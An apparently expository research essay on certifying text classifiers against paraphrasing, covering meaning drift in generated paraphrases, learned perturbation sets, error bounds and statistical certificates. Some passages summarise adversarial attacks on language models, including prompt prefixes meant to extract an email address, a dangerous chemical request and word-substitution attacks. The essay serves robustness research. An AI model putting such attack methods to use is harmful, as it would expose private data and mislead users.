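One could avoid codes by classifying many random paraphrases of the submitted text and taking the most common label. A proof would then need a limit on how much the distribution of paraphrases changes when the attacker replaces x with t. If the top label for x has probability 0.9 and the next has 0.1, the top label stays the same as long as every label's probability shifts by less than 0.4. With Gaussian noise, the distance between the two codes gives such a limit. For a paraphrase generator, one would have to prove the limit for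 every text the attacker might submit, which again requires reasoning about all the generator's possible token choices.

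## How often generated paraphrases change the meaning

Paraphrase generators often change the meaning of the original text, a problem called meaning drift. If many of the texts a generator can write aren't paraphrases, a proof that a classifier gives the same answer on all of them would be of little use.

### Kinds of error

The examples in the table come from three studies. Casadio and colleagues checked Vicuna's rephrasings of chatbot queries. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword short scenes from a test of social bias. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate texts into another language and back many times.

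| Error | Original | Rewording | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted clause | "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" | "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" | Casadio and colleagues |
| Invented content | "Why do i get a bad headache when i don't eat enough" | "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar caused by skipping meals" | Casadio and colleagues |
| Different question | "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" | "does that make it a machine or a person" | Casadio and colleagues |
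| Changed relation | "an engineering candidate for a software company" | "an engineering candidate from a software company" | Chataigner and colleagues |
| Strengthened claim | "missed a lot of work" | "avoided a lot of work" | Chataigner and colleagues |
| Weakened claim | "writing off a passing car" | "causing damage to a passing car" | Mohamed and colleagues |
| Changed name and number | "A lorry driver has been fined"; the car was worth £50,000 | "A bus received a $50,000 fine" | Mohamed and colleagues |

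Some changes in meaning are easy to overlook. Replacing "you" with "it" turns a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general. Two annotators rated the versions as similar in meaning, yet both thought the label had changed. In another paraphrase, "avoided" suggests that the absences were deliberate. One annotator counted this as a change of meaning and another accepted it.

A generator can also drop or add a negation. If it drops the "not" from "Do not take these painkillers with wine", the result recommends what the original forbids. The same change to "Aren't you a chatbot?" is harmless, because the chatbot should make the same disclosure with or without the "not".

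### Where the errors come from

Older generators learned some of their errors from their training data. Iyyer and colleagues trained theirs on ParaNMT-50M, a collection of paraphrase pairs produced by machine translation. Pairs in which the translation system left out a clause or got a name wrong trained the generator to make the same kinds of errors. Translation systems also sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the source.

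Paraphrasing can also change the meaning when the instruction doesn't suit the sentence. Chataigner and colleagues asked their models to switch sentences between active and passive voice, and to return a sentence unchanged if this was impossible. One sentence described two people "trying out for" a college soccer team, which has no natural passive. The model kept the active voice but changed the phrase to "auditioning for". Iyyer and colleagues' generator made a similar error when it forced the burglar sentence into an unsuitable template.

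Asking for variety can have a similar effect. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times. The query "Hair loss!" leaves little to rephrase, and Vicuna produced mock-Shakespearean lines such as "Baldness is upon thee!" Its fifth version of "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" changed the question from how large the chance is to whether it is good. Training can create the same pressure. For example, Yu and colleagues' method gives a higher reward for paraphrases that differ from one another.

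Vicuna also changed the meaning of some queries by taking them too literally. "Where did my period go??" is a worried question about a missed period, but one of Vicuna's rephrasings begins "I seem to have misplaced my period."

### What human judges found

Raters rejected 18.3% of the syntactically controlled paraphrases generated by 2018 models, even after filtering. Vicuna, a model from 2023, did no better. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators compare 290 altered sentences with their originals. Simple rules, such as deleting a word or swapping two letters, produced 190 of these, and Vicuna produced the other 100. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same) and said whether the original's label still applied. In the table, a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a changed meaning. Each cell gives the first and second annotators' figures, in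 percent.

| Queries | Altered by | Meaning changed | Label wrong | Unsure about label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Rules | 13.6 / 16.4 | 0.9 / 4.5 | 10.9 / 10.0 |
| Robot questions | Vicuna | 26 / 24 | 20 / 24 | 2 / 6 |
| Medical queries | Rules | 3.8 / 20.0 | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 2.5 |
| Medical queries | Vicuna | 26 / 30 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 26 |

About a quarter of Vicuna's rephrasings changed the meaning in both datasets, but the effect on the labels was very different. A question about a headache is still a medical question if the rephrasing invents a cause, but a question about robots that loses its last clause is no longer about robots. The number of errors in a set of paraphrases therefore depends on whether the set is supposed to preserve the label or the meaning.

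These figures are rough. Each Vicuna row is based on 50 sentences, so a measured 24% is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 37%. The annotators agreed moderately well about meaning but poorly about labels, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement), so they often objected to different sentences. The errors were hard to spot from the grammar, because both annotators rated at least 94% of Vicuna's rephrasings as perfectly grammatical.

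Chataigner and colleagues ran a larger evaluation with newer models. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 five kinds of instruction and asked for up to five versions of each text. Two annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases, and a third settled disagreements. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instruction, sound natural and keep the meaning. The "meaning changed" columns below show the share of paraphrases that were invalid multiplied by the share of invalid paraphrases that did not keep the meaning. All figures are percentages.

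| Instruction | GPT-4o: valid | GPT-4o: meaning changed | DeepSeek: valid | DeepSeek: meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace prepositions | 82.2 | 2.0 | 65.0 | 2.4 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 76.7 | 9.5 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| Switch active and passive | 33.4 | 20.8 | 38.5 | 10.6 |
| Write formally | 92.1 | 1.8 | 88.7 | 4.1 |
| Use African American English | 71.9 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 0.8 |

The validity rates understate how well the models work for defining a perturbation set, because many of the invalid paraphrases keep the meaning and only break the instruction, for example by changing a verb when the instruction covered only prepositions. Roughly 8% of all the paraphrases are counted as changing the meaning. The true figure may be slightly higher, because each invalid paraphrase seems to be counted under only one type of error, so some of those that broke the instruction may also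 have changed the meaning.

The synonym figures are especially uncertain. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.23 for GPT-4o's synonyms and 0.16 for DeepSeek's. The near-perfect preservation of meaning in African American English is also somewhat uncertain, because none of the annotators had formal expertise in the dialect.

Other recent checks suggest lower rates but are harder to interpret. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) asked ChatGPT to make specific linguistic changes, such as replacing a word or reordering a phrase. Of the changes it made wrongly, 17% altered the meaning, so the rate over all outputs is presumably lower.

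*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that its authors judged 20 paraphrases in each language, and it describes one failure in English. The question asked which two terms people use to describe weather. The paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The new wording is accurate, but it no longer consists of two terms. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 25%.

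Generators trained to cause failures may well change the meaning more often, since human annotators rejected 17% of the sampled paraphrases in Yu and colleagues' study. Newer general-purpose models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but no one seems to have published a comparable human evaluation of them.

### Why a low average is not enough

A few wrong paraphrases do little harm in training data, but a robustness requirement that covers a whole perturbation set applies to every paraphrase in it, including the wrong ones.

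Suppose that a generator changes the meaning 5% of the time and that its errors are independent. The probability that a set of 100 paraphrases contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. With an error rate of 1%, it is still 63%. For the set to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate must be below about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

The same calculation applies to the boxes of Casadio and colleagues, who had about four Vicuna rephrasings of each robot question. If 20% of rephrasings have the wrong label and the errors are independent, about 59% of the boxes have at least one mislabeled rephrasing among the points that define them.

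However, real errors cluster in particular texts. When asked to change the grammatical voice of each text, DeepSeek returned five versions, and 61.5% of all versions were invalid. If the failures were independent, about 91% of the texts would have at least one valid version. Only 75.8% did, presumably because some texts have no natural passive. Clustering leaves more sets with no invalid paraphrases than the formula predicts, but the remaining sets then contain several each.

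A very low error rate is also hard to confirm by hand. Even if annotators found no errors in 4,452 independent paraphrases, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.07%. A rate of 0.07% is still too high to reliably produce a set of 100 paraphrases free of errors.

### Paraphrasing the paraphrases

Feeding a paraphrase generator its own output enlarges the set of paraphrases, but the texts drift in meaning. Jia and colleagues ruled out repeated substitution for synonyms for a similar reason, since a chain of individually plausible substitutions connected "good" with "terrible".

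Mohamed and colleagues took 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B translated each passage into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver's load of slabs fell off and wrote off a £50,000 car. After Llama had translated the story into Thai and back twice, the load was a single slab and the car was only damaged. After ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

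To measure the loss, they used FActScore, which splits a text into separate statements and has a judge, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. On the news articles, the score fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. They suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. In a harder version, each round passed through both French and Thai, with a model chosen at random for each step. Nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds, after which only about 6% of the statements still agreed with the original. After 100 rounds, about 4% did.

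Factual accuracy also fell when the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English, without translation, despite instructions to preserve the full meaning. It fell steadily and had not levelled off after 100 rounds. More restrictive translation prompts and a lower temperature both slowed the loss. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's accuracy when translating through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

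That stability may come with less variety. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing tends to settle into a recurring cycle of wordings instead of producing new ones. A chain that stops drifting may therefore add little more to the set.

Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters. Larger models probably lose information more slowly, but they still make errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured the damage that language models do to documents over repeated edits. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stronger models that mostly distorted content or made it up. A second analysis, which tagged individual failures, found a smaller difference, with deletion at 28–43% across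 models. A shift away from deletion makes paraphrases harder to check, because a missing clause often makes a text noticeably shorter and a wrong one may not.

### Variety against fidelity

A generator that copies its input never changes the meaning, but it adds nothing to the set of paraphrases. Asking a generator for more variety tends to make it change the meaning more often, but the size of the edits doesn't fully explain this. In the study by Chataigner and colleagues, formal rewriting changed nearly as much of each text as synonym substitution did (about 23% against 26%), but it changed the meaning far less often.

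It seems to matter more whether the text has as many alternatives as the prompt requests. Ordinary sentences can usually be made more formal, but few have five good sets of synonyms. Both models still returned five. One of DeepSeek's began "The family with young offspring needed a novel lodger" and later described the family's friends as "fascinated" by the room, when they were only interested in it.

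For prepositions, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.2 versions per text and DeepSeek returned 3.3. A smaller share of DeepSeek's versions were valid, but most of the additional failures broke the instruction without changing the meaning. Someone who wants a varied set could accept many of these, but would need a way to separate them from the real errors.

### What filters remove and miss

Automatic filters usually measure how close a paraphrase is to the original, so they are poor at catching small changes that matter. Casadio and colleagues, for example, used six word-level rules, one of which negates the verb, and filtered the resulting variants by cosine similarity. For robot questions, the filter kept 17,209 of 17,340 word-level variants, so it must have let through at least 95% of the negated ones. Most of these are harmless, but a filter that misses negations here is unlikely to catch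 them in medical instructions.

The same filter kept 92% of Vicuna's medical rephrasings, although the annotators thought that 26–30% of a sample had changed in meaning. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the rephrasings the filter kept had changed in meaning, even if all those it removed had too.

Chataigner and colleagues filtered paraphrases with three tests. A paraphrase had to have a similarity above 0.75, its perplexity could not be much higher than the original's, and a rule or classifier had to confirm that it followed the instruction. Annotators accepted 92.6% of the formal paraphrases that passed, but only 42.6% of the changes of voice. They accepted 66.6% of the synonym paraphrases that passed, which is no improvement on the about 70% they had accepted before filtering. These results may be optimistic because Chataigner and colleagues chose the thresholds using the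 same annotations.

The filter both accepted flawed paraphrases and rejected good ones. It accepted "The family for young kids needed a new roommate", which is close to the original despite a wrong preposition. It also rejected a faithful formal account of a job interview because the wording was too different. A stricter similarity threshold would reject more of the faithful but differently worded paraphrases that add variety to a set, and might still accept the sentence with the wrong preposition.

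Some researchers rely on similarity scores alone to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, studied models that translate mathematical statements from English into a formal language for proof checkers. They made paraphrases by having two models translate the formal statements back into English, then compared these with the existing English versions. They took cosine similarities of roughly 0.62 to 0.78 as confirmation that the meaning had not changed, and reported no human check. Most of these scores are below Chataigner and colleagues' threshold, although the two studies may have used different encoders. If a model then formalises the two versions differently, it is unclear whether the model was sensitive to the wording or correctly translated a different statement.

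A language model can also act as the judge. In Yu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 accepted nearly the same share of paraphrases as people did, but it may have accepted different ones. *SPARTA* (2025), which searches a text autoencoder's latent space for rewordings that mislead image models, reports that such judges often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. It therefore gives the judge more precise instructions and accepts only the top score of 5. It also discards paraphrases that are semantically distant from the original, which brings back the weaknesses of a similarity filter.

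Another option is to use the generator's prompt to prevent certain errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instructs its generator to avoid negations and to keep questions as questions. This should reduce two kinds of error before any filtering, but avoiding negations would also exclude "Aren't you a chatbot?" from the paraphrases of "Am I speaking with a person?"

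## What a certificate over a learned set promises

Generators and filters both make mistakes, so even a flawless proof over a learned perturbation set covers different texts from the ones its users care about. Let T(x) be the set of true paraphrases of x, and let S(x) be the learned set. (Readers disagree about borderline paraphrases, but a sharp line makes the argument simpler.) Suppose also that the specification model stays exactly as it was when someone made the proof. The certificate then guarantees that

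h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x).

This guarantee covers only the texts in S(x), which may differ from T(x), the set of true paraphrases. If the classifier labels x correctly, it also correctly labels every true paraphrase in S(x), but it may mislabel true paraphrases outside S(x). It must also give x's label to every text in S(x) that isn't a true paraphrase, even where that label is wrong.

### Six rewordings of one question

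Suppose a classifier flags dangerous combinations of drugs and drinks, and correctly flags "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The learned set contains every text a generator produces from codes within distance 1 of the centre of its latent ball. The table lists six candidate rewordings, each with an invented distance from the centre to the nearest code that produces it.

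| Candidate | Distance | In S(x) | In T(x) | Correct label | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I safely take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Dangerous | Correct |
| "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water?" | 0.6 | Yes | No | Safe | Wrong |
| "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of whisky?" | 0.7 | Yes | No | Dangerous | Correct |
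| "Is a glass of wine safe with these painkillers?" | 1.5 | No | Yes | Dangerous | None |
| "Do these painkillers come in a smaller bottle?" | 1.8 | No | No | Safe | None |
| "these painkillers + glass of wine, safe??" | 2.2 | No | Yes | Dangerous | None |

The certificate covers only one of the three true paraphrases. The classifier may well label the other two correctly, but the certificate would still be valid if it got both wrong. The learned set also wrongly includes the whisky question. This does no harm here because the label matches, but it would matter for a system that had to answer questions instead of flagging them.

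The water question is the most serious problem, because a classifier that can tell wine from water cannot get this certificate. The verifier would report the classifier's correct answer about water as a counterexample. A developer who kept training until the proof succeeded would remove a distinction the classifier needs.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that altered the correct class according to human labellers. The classifiers were provably robust to some of these changes, so the proofs guaranteed the wrong answer. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers less sensitive to such changes.

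### Why no radius removes both errors

For a fixed generator and centre, increasing the radius can add missing paraphrases to S(x) but can't remove a spurious member, because a larger latent ball contains every smaller one. In the example, a radius of 0.5 excludes the water question but includes only one of the three true paraphrases. A radius of 2.2 includes all three, along with the questions about water, whisky and bottle size. No radius gives exactly T(x), because the water question lies closer to the centre than two of the true paraphrases.

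A radius around a text can include all its paraphrases and exclude every text with a different meaning only if the paraphrases are all closer to the original. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested this on sentence vectors of 209 short questions from the benchmark HotpotQA. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and 15 edits that changed its meaning, and a panel of three language models checked them. All the paraphrases were closer than all the edits for only 29.7% of the questions with OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-3-large, and for 19.6% with an open encoder.

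Narrower definitions of a paraphrase worked much better. When Koomullil allowed only changes of spacing, capitals and punctuation, and compared them with edits that swapped one named entity for another, a suitable radius existed for 96.7% of the questions. When the comparison was between full rephrasings and edits to a single attribute, such as a date, a suitable radius existed for 45.0%.

The same test on 64 paragraphs (median length about 110 tokens) succeeded for all 64 with OpenAI's encoder and for 63 with the open one. This is surprisingly good. In the median paragraph, the nearest edit had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.8 with the original. That is a large shift for one changed fact in 110 tokens, so the edits may have altered more of the text than intended. The test also used distances between sentence vectors. The latent space of a generator trained on paraphrase pairs might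 separate the two groups better, but no one seems to have measured this.

### From sets to error rates

A weaker guarantee concerns how often the classifier fails. Let P be the distribution of rewordings of x that users actually write, and let Q be the distribution of the generator's outputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts:

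TV(P, Q) = max over sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Now let A be the set of texts that the classifier gets wrong. A is one of the sets B, so P(A) − Q(A) is at most TV(P, Q), and therefore

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q).

A classifier's error rate on real rewordings is at most its error rate on generated ones plus the distance between the two distributions. If the classifier fails on 1% of generated rewordings and the distance is 0.2, it fails on at most 21% of real ones.

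The real error rate can reach this limit. Suppose the distributions of generated and user-written texts share 80% of their probability, and this part includes all the generated texts that the classifier gets wrong. The generator's other 20% falls on texts that no user writes. The users' other 20% falls on wordings that the generator never produces, and the classifier gets all of these wrong. The real error rate is then 21%, which is the 1% error on generated texts plus 20%. Reducing the error on generated texts to 0.01% would lower the limit only to 20.01%, so once that error is small, improving the generator can lower the limit far more than reducing the error further.

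A proof over all of S(x) gives a simpler limit. It guarantees that the classifier is correct on every true paraphrase in S(x), so the error rate on real rewordings is at most the share of them that lie outside the set. This share can be much smaller than the total variation distance. For example, if the generator can write everything that users write, but with very different frequencies, the share is 0 while the distance may be large.

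Both limits concern typical users. An attacker who finds a wording outside S(x) can use it every time, however rarely ordinary users would write it.

### Hu and colleagues' bound

The bound that Hu and colleagues prove for their adversarial training is the same inequality for a loss instead of an error rate. They assume that the loss always lies between −M and M. They also assume that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the real prompts for an answer and the diffusion model's prompts for it is at most ε. It follows that

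|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_pop is the average loss on real prompts and R_diff is the average loss on generated ones. The proof applies the inequality to each harmful answer and then takes the average. The factor 2M is the width of the range in which the loss can vary. An error counts as either 0 or 1, so its range has width 1 and the bound becomes ε, as above.

Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε and never measure it. They cite the improvement from training on more prompts per request as evidence for the theorem, but they used the same generator throughout, so ε did not change. More samples give a better estimate of R_diff but do not bring R_diff any closer to R_pop.

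The theorem also describes the generator's unfiltered output, but training used only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 prompts. Restricting a distribution to 1.6% of its probability moves it a distance of 0.984. Even with a perfect diffusion model, the filtered prompts would be almost as far from the real distribution as possible, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing about them. Filtering may still help training, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

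### Why the distance is hard to estimate for text

Calculating the distance directly would require the probability of every text under both distributions. We can compute a generator's probabilities, at least in principle, but nobody knows the probability that a user will write a particular sentence, so we can only collect examples of what users write.

Comparing examples directly doesn't work, because there are too many possible sentences. Suppose users and the generator both choose uniformly from the same million rewordings, so the true distance is 0. If we draw 1,000 from each, we expect only about one match, and the distance measured on the samples would be about 0.999.

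A detector trained to distinguish human from generated text is more informative. If its accuracy on an equal mixture of the two is a, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of only 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2, enough to raise the limit in the earlier example to 21%. But the certificate requires an upper limit on the distance, and a detector gives only a lower one. If the detector does no better than chance, the distributions may be close, or the detector may be poor.

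### What random samples can show

Estimating the error rate under the generator is much easier. As with the paraphrase attacks, if 300 independent draws produce no failures, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method extends this calculation to any number of failures. Its usual two-sided version, which also allows for error in the other direction, gives an upper limit of about 1.2% for the same 300 draws.

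Ruling out a failure rate of q takes about 3/q draws without a failure. If the only bad wording has a probability of one in ten million, that means about 30 million draws, but an attacker needs to find that wording only once.

Random sampling can miss rare harmful answers, as experiments in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) show. The experiments examine how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a dangerous request, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed chemical names. Random sampling found no harmful answers and gave upper limits on their probability between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the settings. A search using the same number of tokens followed the continuations most likely to become harmful and added up the exact probabilities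 of the harmful answers it found. At one setting, the total was about 6 in 10 million. At that rate, random sampling would need around 1.7 million answers, on average, to find a harmful one.

One could search a paraphrase generator's possible outputs in a similar way. However, the method assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. A classifier's mistake on half a sentence may disappear once the sentence is complete, so a search for misclassified paraphrases would have to finish each one before counting it.

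### Certificates that state their distribution

Some recent certificates for language models make the distribution of prompts an explicit part of the result. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying this distribution. The user writes a program that draws a random prompt, gives it to the model and passes the response to a judge. *Lumos* runs the program many times and computes bounds on the probability of an acceptable response, often with the Clopper–Pearson method. Readers can see what the certificate covers by reading the program.

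In one set of tests, the program placed objects in a driving simulator and asked Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both images and text, about the scene. Each certificate used 200 samples to bound the probability of a correct answer with 95% confidence. When the question was whether a right turn was possible, that probability was between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. A certificate labeled only "right turns" would omit the weather, which mattered most.

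The settings used to generate responses can matter just as much. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often models avoided revealing an email address when a prompt began with a prefix that randomly mixed instructions designed to extract it. With one response per prompt at the default settings, Qwen-3 4B avoided revealing the address with a probability between 94% and 99%. They also used *BEAVER* (2025), which computes firm lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt satisfies a rule, across all the responses the model could give. For the same model, these limits averaged 52% and 76%. Both results average over random prefixes, so neither describes the worst prefix an attacker could choose.

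A *Lumos* program can also call a paraphrase generator to vary its prompts. *Lumos* checks that the generator returns text but can't check that the text keeps its meaning. Chaudhary and colleagues also require every outside tool to behave the same way on each call and keep no memory between calls, because the statistical limits assume independent draws from one distribution. This condition fails if a company updates a hosted generator during the test. The results also depend on the judge's accuracy.

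In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models against random changes, not adversarial ones. Their experiments change the prompt format and make small alterations such as keyboard typos. Their bound on how far a model's internal value moves combines the average shift that the random changes cause with an allowance for variation around that average. Both depend on the kind of change, so a certificate for typos doesn't carry over to paraphrases.

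### What a certificate should name

No one seems to have produced a proof over everything a realistic paraphrase generator can write from a latent ball. If someone did, an honest statement of the result might read as follows, with invented numbers:

Version 12 of the classifier gives the original text's label to every text that version 4 of the generator produces from codes within 1.0 of the centre. The generator always picks the most probable token, and a similarity filter discards some of its outputs. The resulting set contained 240 of 300 rewordings written by users. Reviewers found that 6 of 300 texts sampled from the set needed a different label.

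The generator's version matters because a retrained generator may produce different texts from the same codes. Koomullil therefore records digital fingerprints of the model and its tokenizer, together with the vectors used in the proof, so an auditor can repeat the calculation without calling the model again. He also lists the paraphraser's faithfulness as an assumption, though listing it doesn't show that it holds.

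The decoding settings and the radius determine which texts the generator can produce. A proof over all possible outputs is realistic only if the generator doesn't sample its tokens at random, because random sampling could produce nearly any text in the language. A statistical certificate can allow random sampling, but it has to state the temperature, because that changes how often each text appears.

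The filter removes texts from the set, but users can still write them. If it discards a good but unusual paraphrase, the certificate no longer covers that text when a user sends it.

The coverage test estimates what share of real users' rewordings the learned set contains. With 240 of 300 test rewordings inside the set, we can be 95% confident that it covers at least about 76% of such rewordings. The proof then limits the classifier's errors on real rewordings to about 24%, without any estimate of the total variation distance. The test rewordings have to come from the people who will use the system, because we could not learn what the generator leaves out from a second sample of its output. For a latent ball, we check whether a rewording belongs to the set by searching the ball for a code that produces it. If the search fails, the cautious choice is to count the rewording as uncovered.

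Coverage alone is easy to inflate, since a set of every possible text covers all real rewordings. So the statement also needs the reviewers' count of texts with the wrong label. That count can be high, as it was when annotators judged Vicuna's rephrasings.

### Whether the limited promise is worth having

Certificates for images have similar limits, since a pixel ball leaves out fog, rotation and most other changes that don't stop people from recognizing what an image shows. Researchers still find these certificates useful for comparing classifiers, and a fixed learned set would allow the same comparison for text. A developer could also require each new version of a classifier to pass on the same set. If the set has few spurious members, a certificate rules out a large group of failures, and testers can spend their time on wordings outside the set.

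Showing that a model fails also takes less evidence than showing that it is robust. Qwen2-VL's failures in simulated rain are real failures even if the simulator poorly reflects how often it rains. Failures on a paraphrase set are also real, provided that someone checks that the failing texts are true paraphrases. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable across so many possible prompts, so statistical guarantees are the strongest available for deployed language models. That seems right for the largest models, though deterministic proofs over a region of sentence vectors are still possible for a small classifier.

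The main objection to such certificates is that people may misread them. "Provably robust to paraphrasing" sounds like a claim about T(x), and the precision of the proof makes it easy to forget that a model produced S(x). The gap between robustness over S(x) and robustness over T(x) may also grow with use, because developers who train against one generator have a reason to improve only on its style of rewording. In the worst case, the certificate counts a mistake as a success, as with the question about water.

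A correct guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Koomullil proves a limit on how much a search engine's similarity scores can change when a user replaces a query with one of a listed set of variants. The limit holds, but 81–85% of the tested paraphrases of short questions changed which documents appeared in the top ten, and the limit barely helped predict which paraphrases would do so.

These objections apply less to a certificate that comes with figures for its coverage and its spurious members than to a proof alone. Without those two figures, a developer can always pass by choosing an easier set. Koomullil recommends restrictive sets for short queries, and the one with the best result allows changes only to spacing, capitals and punctuation. He calls these changes "surface-close paraphrase". A customer who saw only that phrase might reasonably expect the certificate to cover "Is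 a glass of wine safe with these painkillers?", but it doesn't.

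## When the model that defines the set is wrong or attacked

Measuring coverage and counting spurious members both require judging which texts are true paraphrases. A perturbation set can contain millions of texts, so another model usually makes most of these judgements. Sceptics object that this checker is also a trained model and makes mistakes, as the generator does, so it needs a checker of its own, and so on.

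Existing work already shows the start of this regress. In *destroR*, an altered Bangla text counts as keeping its meaning if an encoder called LaBSE places it close enough to the original. LaBSE can overestimate the similarity of very short texts, and people had not yet checked the benchmark's results. *SPARTA* adds a language model as judge, though the reliability of such judges is also an open question. An additional checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of the drifted paraphrases and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If they learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and up to 10% could get past both.

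Sceptics can also argue that a perfectly reliable paraphrase checker, which a certificate needs, would already provide a robust but slow classifier for every rewording of a labelled text. To classify a new text, one would compare it with labelled texts until the checker found a paraphrase, then copy that text's label.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related result about detectors, which are classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose a detector labels x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every input x̂ within ε/2 of x:

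1. If the detector accepts x̂, use its label.
2. Otherwise, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′.

The search can always succeed, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the label is right. The search is usually too slow to run, but the theorem is a useful test of published claims. For 12 of 14 detection methods, Tramèr found that the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Later attacks completely broke many of these methods.

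The theorem doesn't transfer directly to paraphrase. With pixels, we can measure whether x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, but with paraphrases the search would have to run through the texts that mean the same as x̂, and identifying those is the original problem. A paraphrase checker is also given both texts, whereas Tramèr's detector is given only the altered input, which may make checking easier. His result is a reason to be suspicious of a checker that seems very reliable, but it doesn't show that such a checker is impossible.

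### How a search collects the generator's mistakes

Ordinary errors, such as the omitted clauses and changed names in generated paraphrases, become much more common once someone searches for failures. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 paraphrases, and 50 of them have drifted in meaning. The classifier changes its answer on 1% of the faithful ones and on 60% of the drifted ones, often because the correct answer really has changed. The expected number of changed answers is then

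0.01 × 950 + 0.60 × 50 = 9.5 + 30 = 39.5.

Of these, 30, or about three quarters, come from drifted paraphrases. Most of the "successful attacks" are therefore generator errors, even though the generator was right 95% of the time.

Improving the classifier makes this worse. If it changes its answer on only 0.1% of the faithful paraphrases, 97% of the successes come from drifted paraphrases. A verifier has the same problem, because it searches for any member of S(x) that gets a different label, and a drifted member is often the easiest to find.

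A checker that removes 90% of the drifted paraphrases and keeps all the faithful ones would reduce the drifted share of successes from 76% to 24%. This estimate assumes that nobody optimises against the checker in the way that the training method of Yu and colleagues does.

Most of the human evidence comes from attacks that substitute single words. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that turned a negative sentence positive by replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", so the classifier's changed answer was correct. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants rated how well adversarial texts preserved the original's meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.11, and the averages for individual attacks ranged from 1.7 to 2.67.

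*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that crowd workers generally disagreed that the substituted words preserved the meaning. Some of the attacks drew their candidates from the 48 or 50 words that a language model ranked most likely in that position. Words chosen this way fit the context but may mean something else, just as "water" and "wine" fit the painkiller question equally well.

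Other results are more favourable to the attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced an attack called TextFooler and asked people to label 100 of its adversarial film reviews and 100 of its adversarial entailment examples. Their labels matched those of the originals for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the entailment examples. In the worked example, if a weak classifier changes its answer on half of the faithful paraphrases, drifted paraphrases make up only 6% of the successful attacks. The same generator can therefore look more accurate against a weak classifier than against a strong one, which could explain both kinds of finding.

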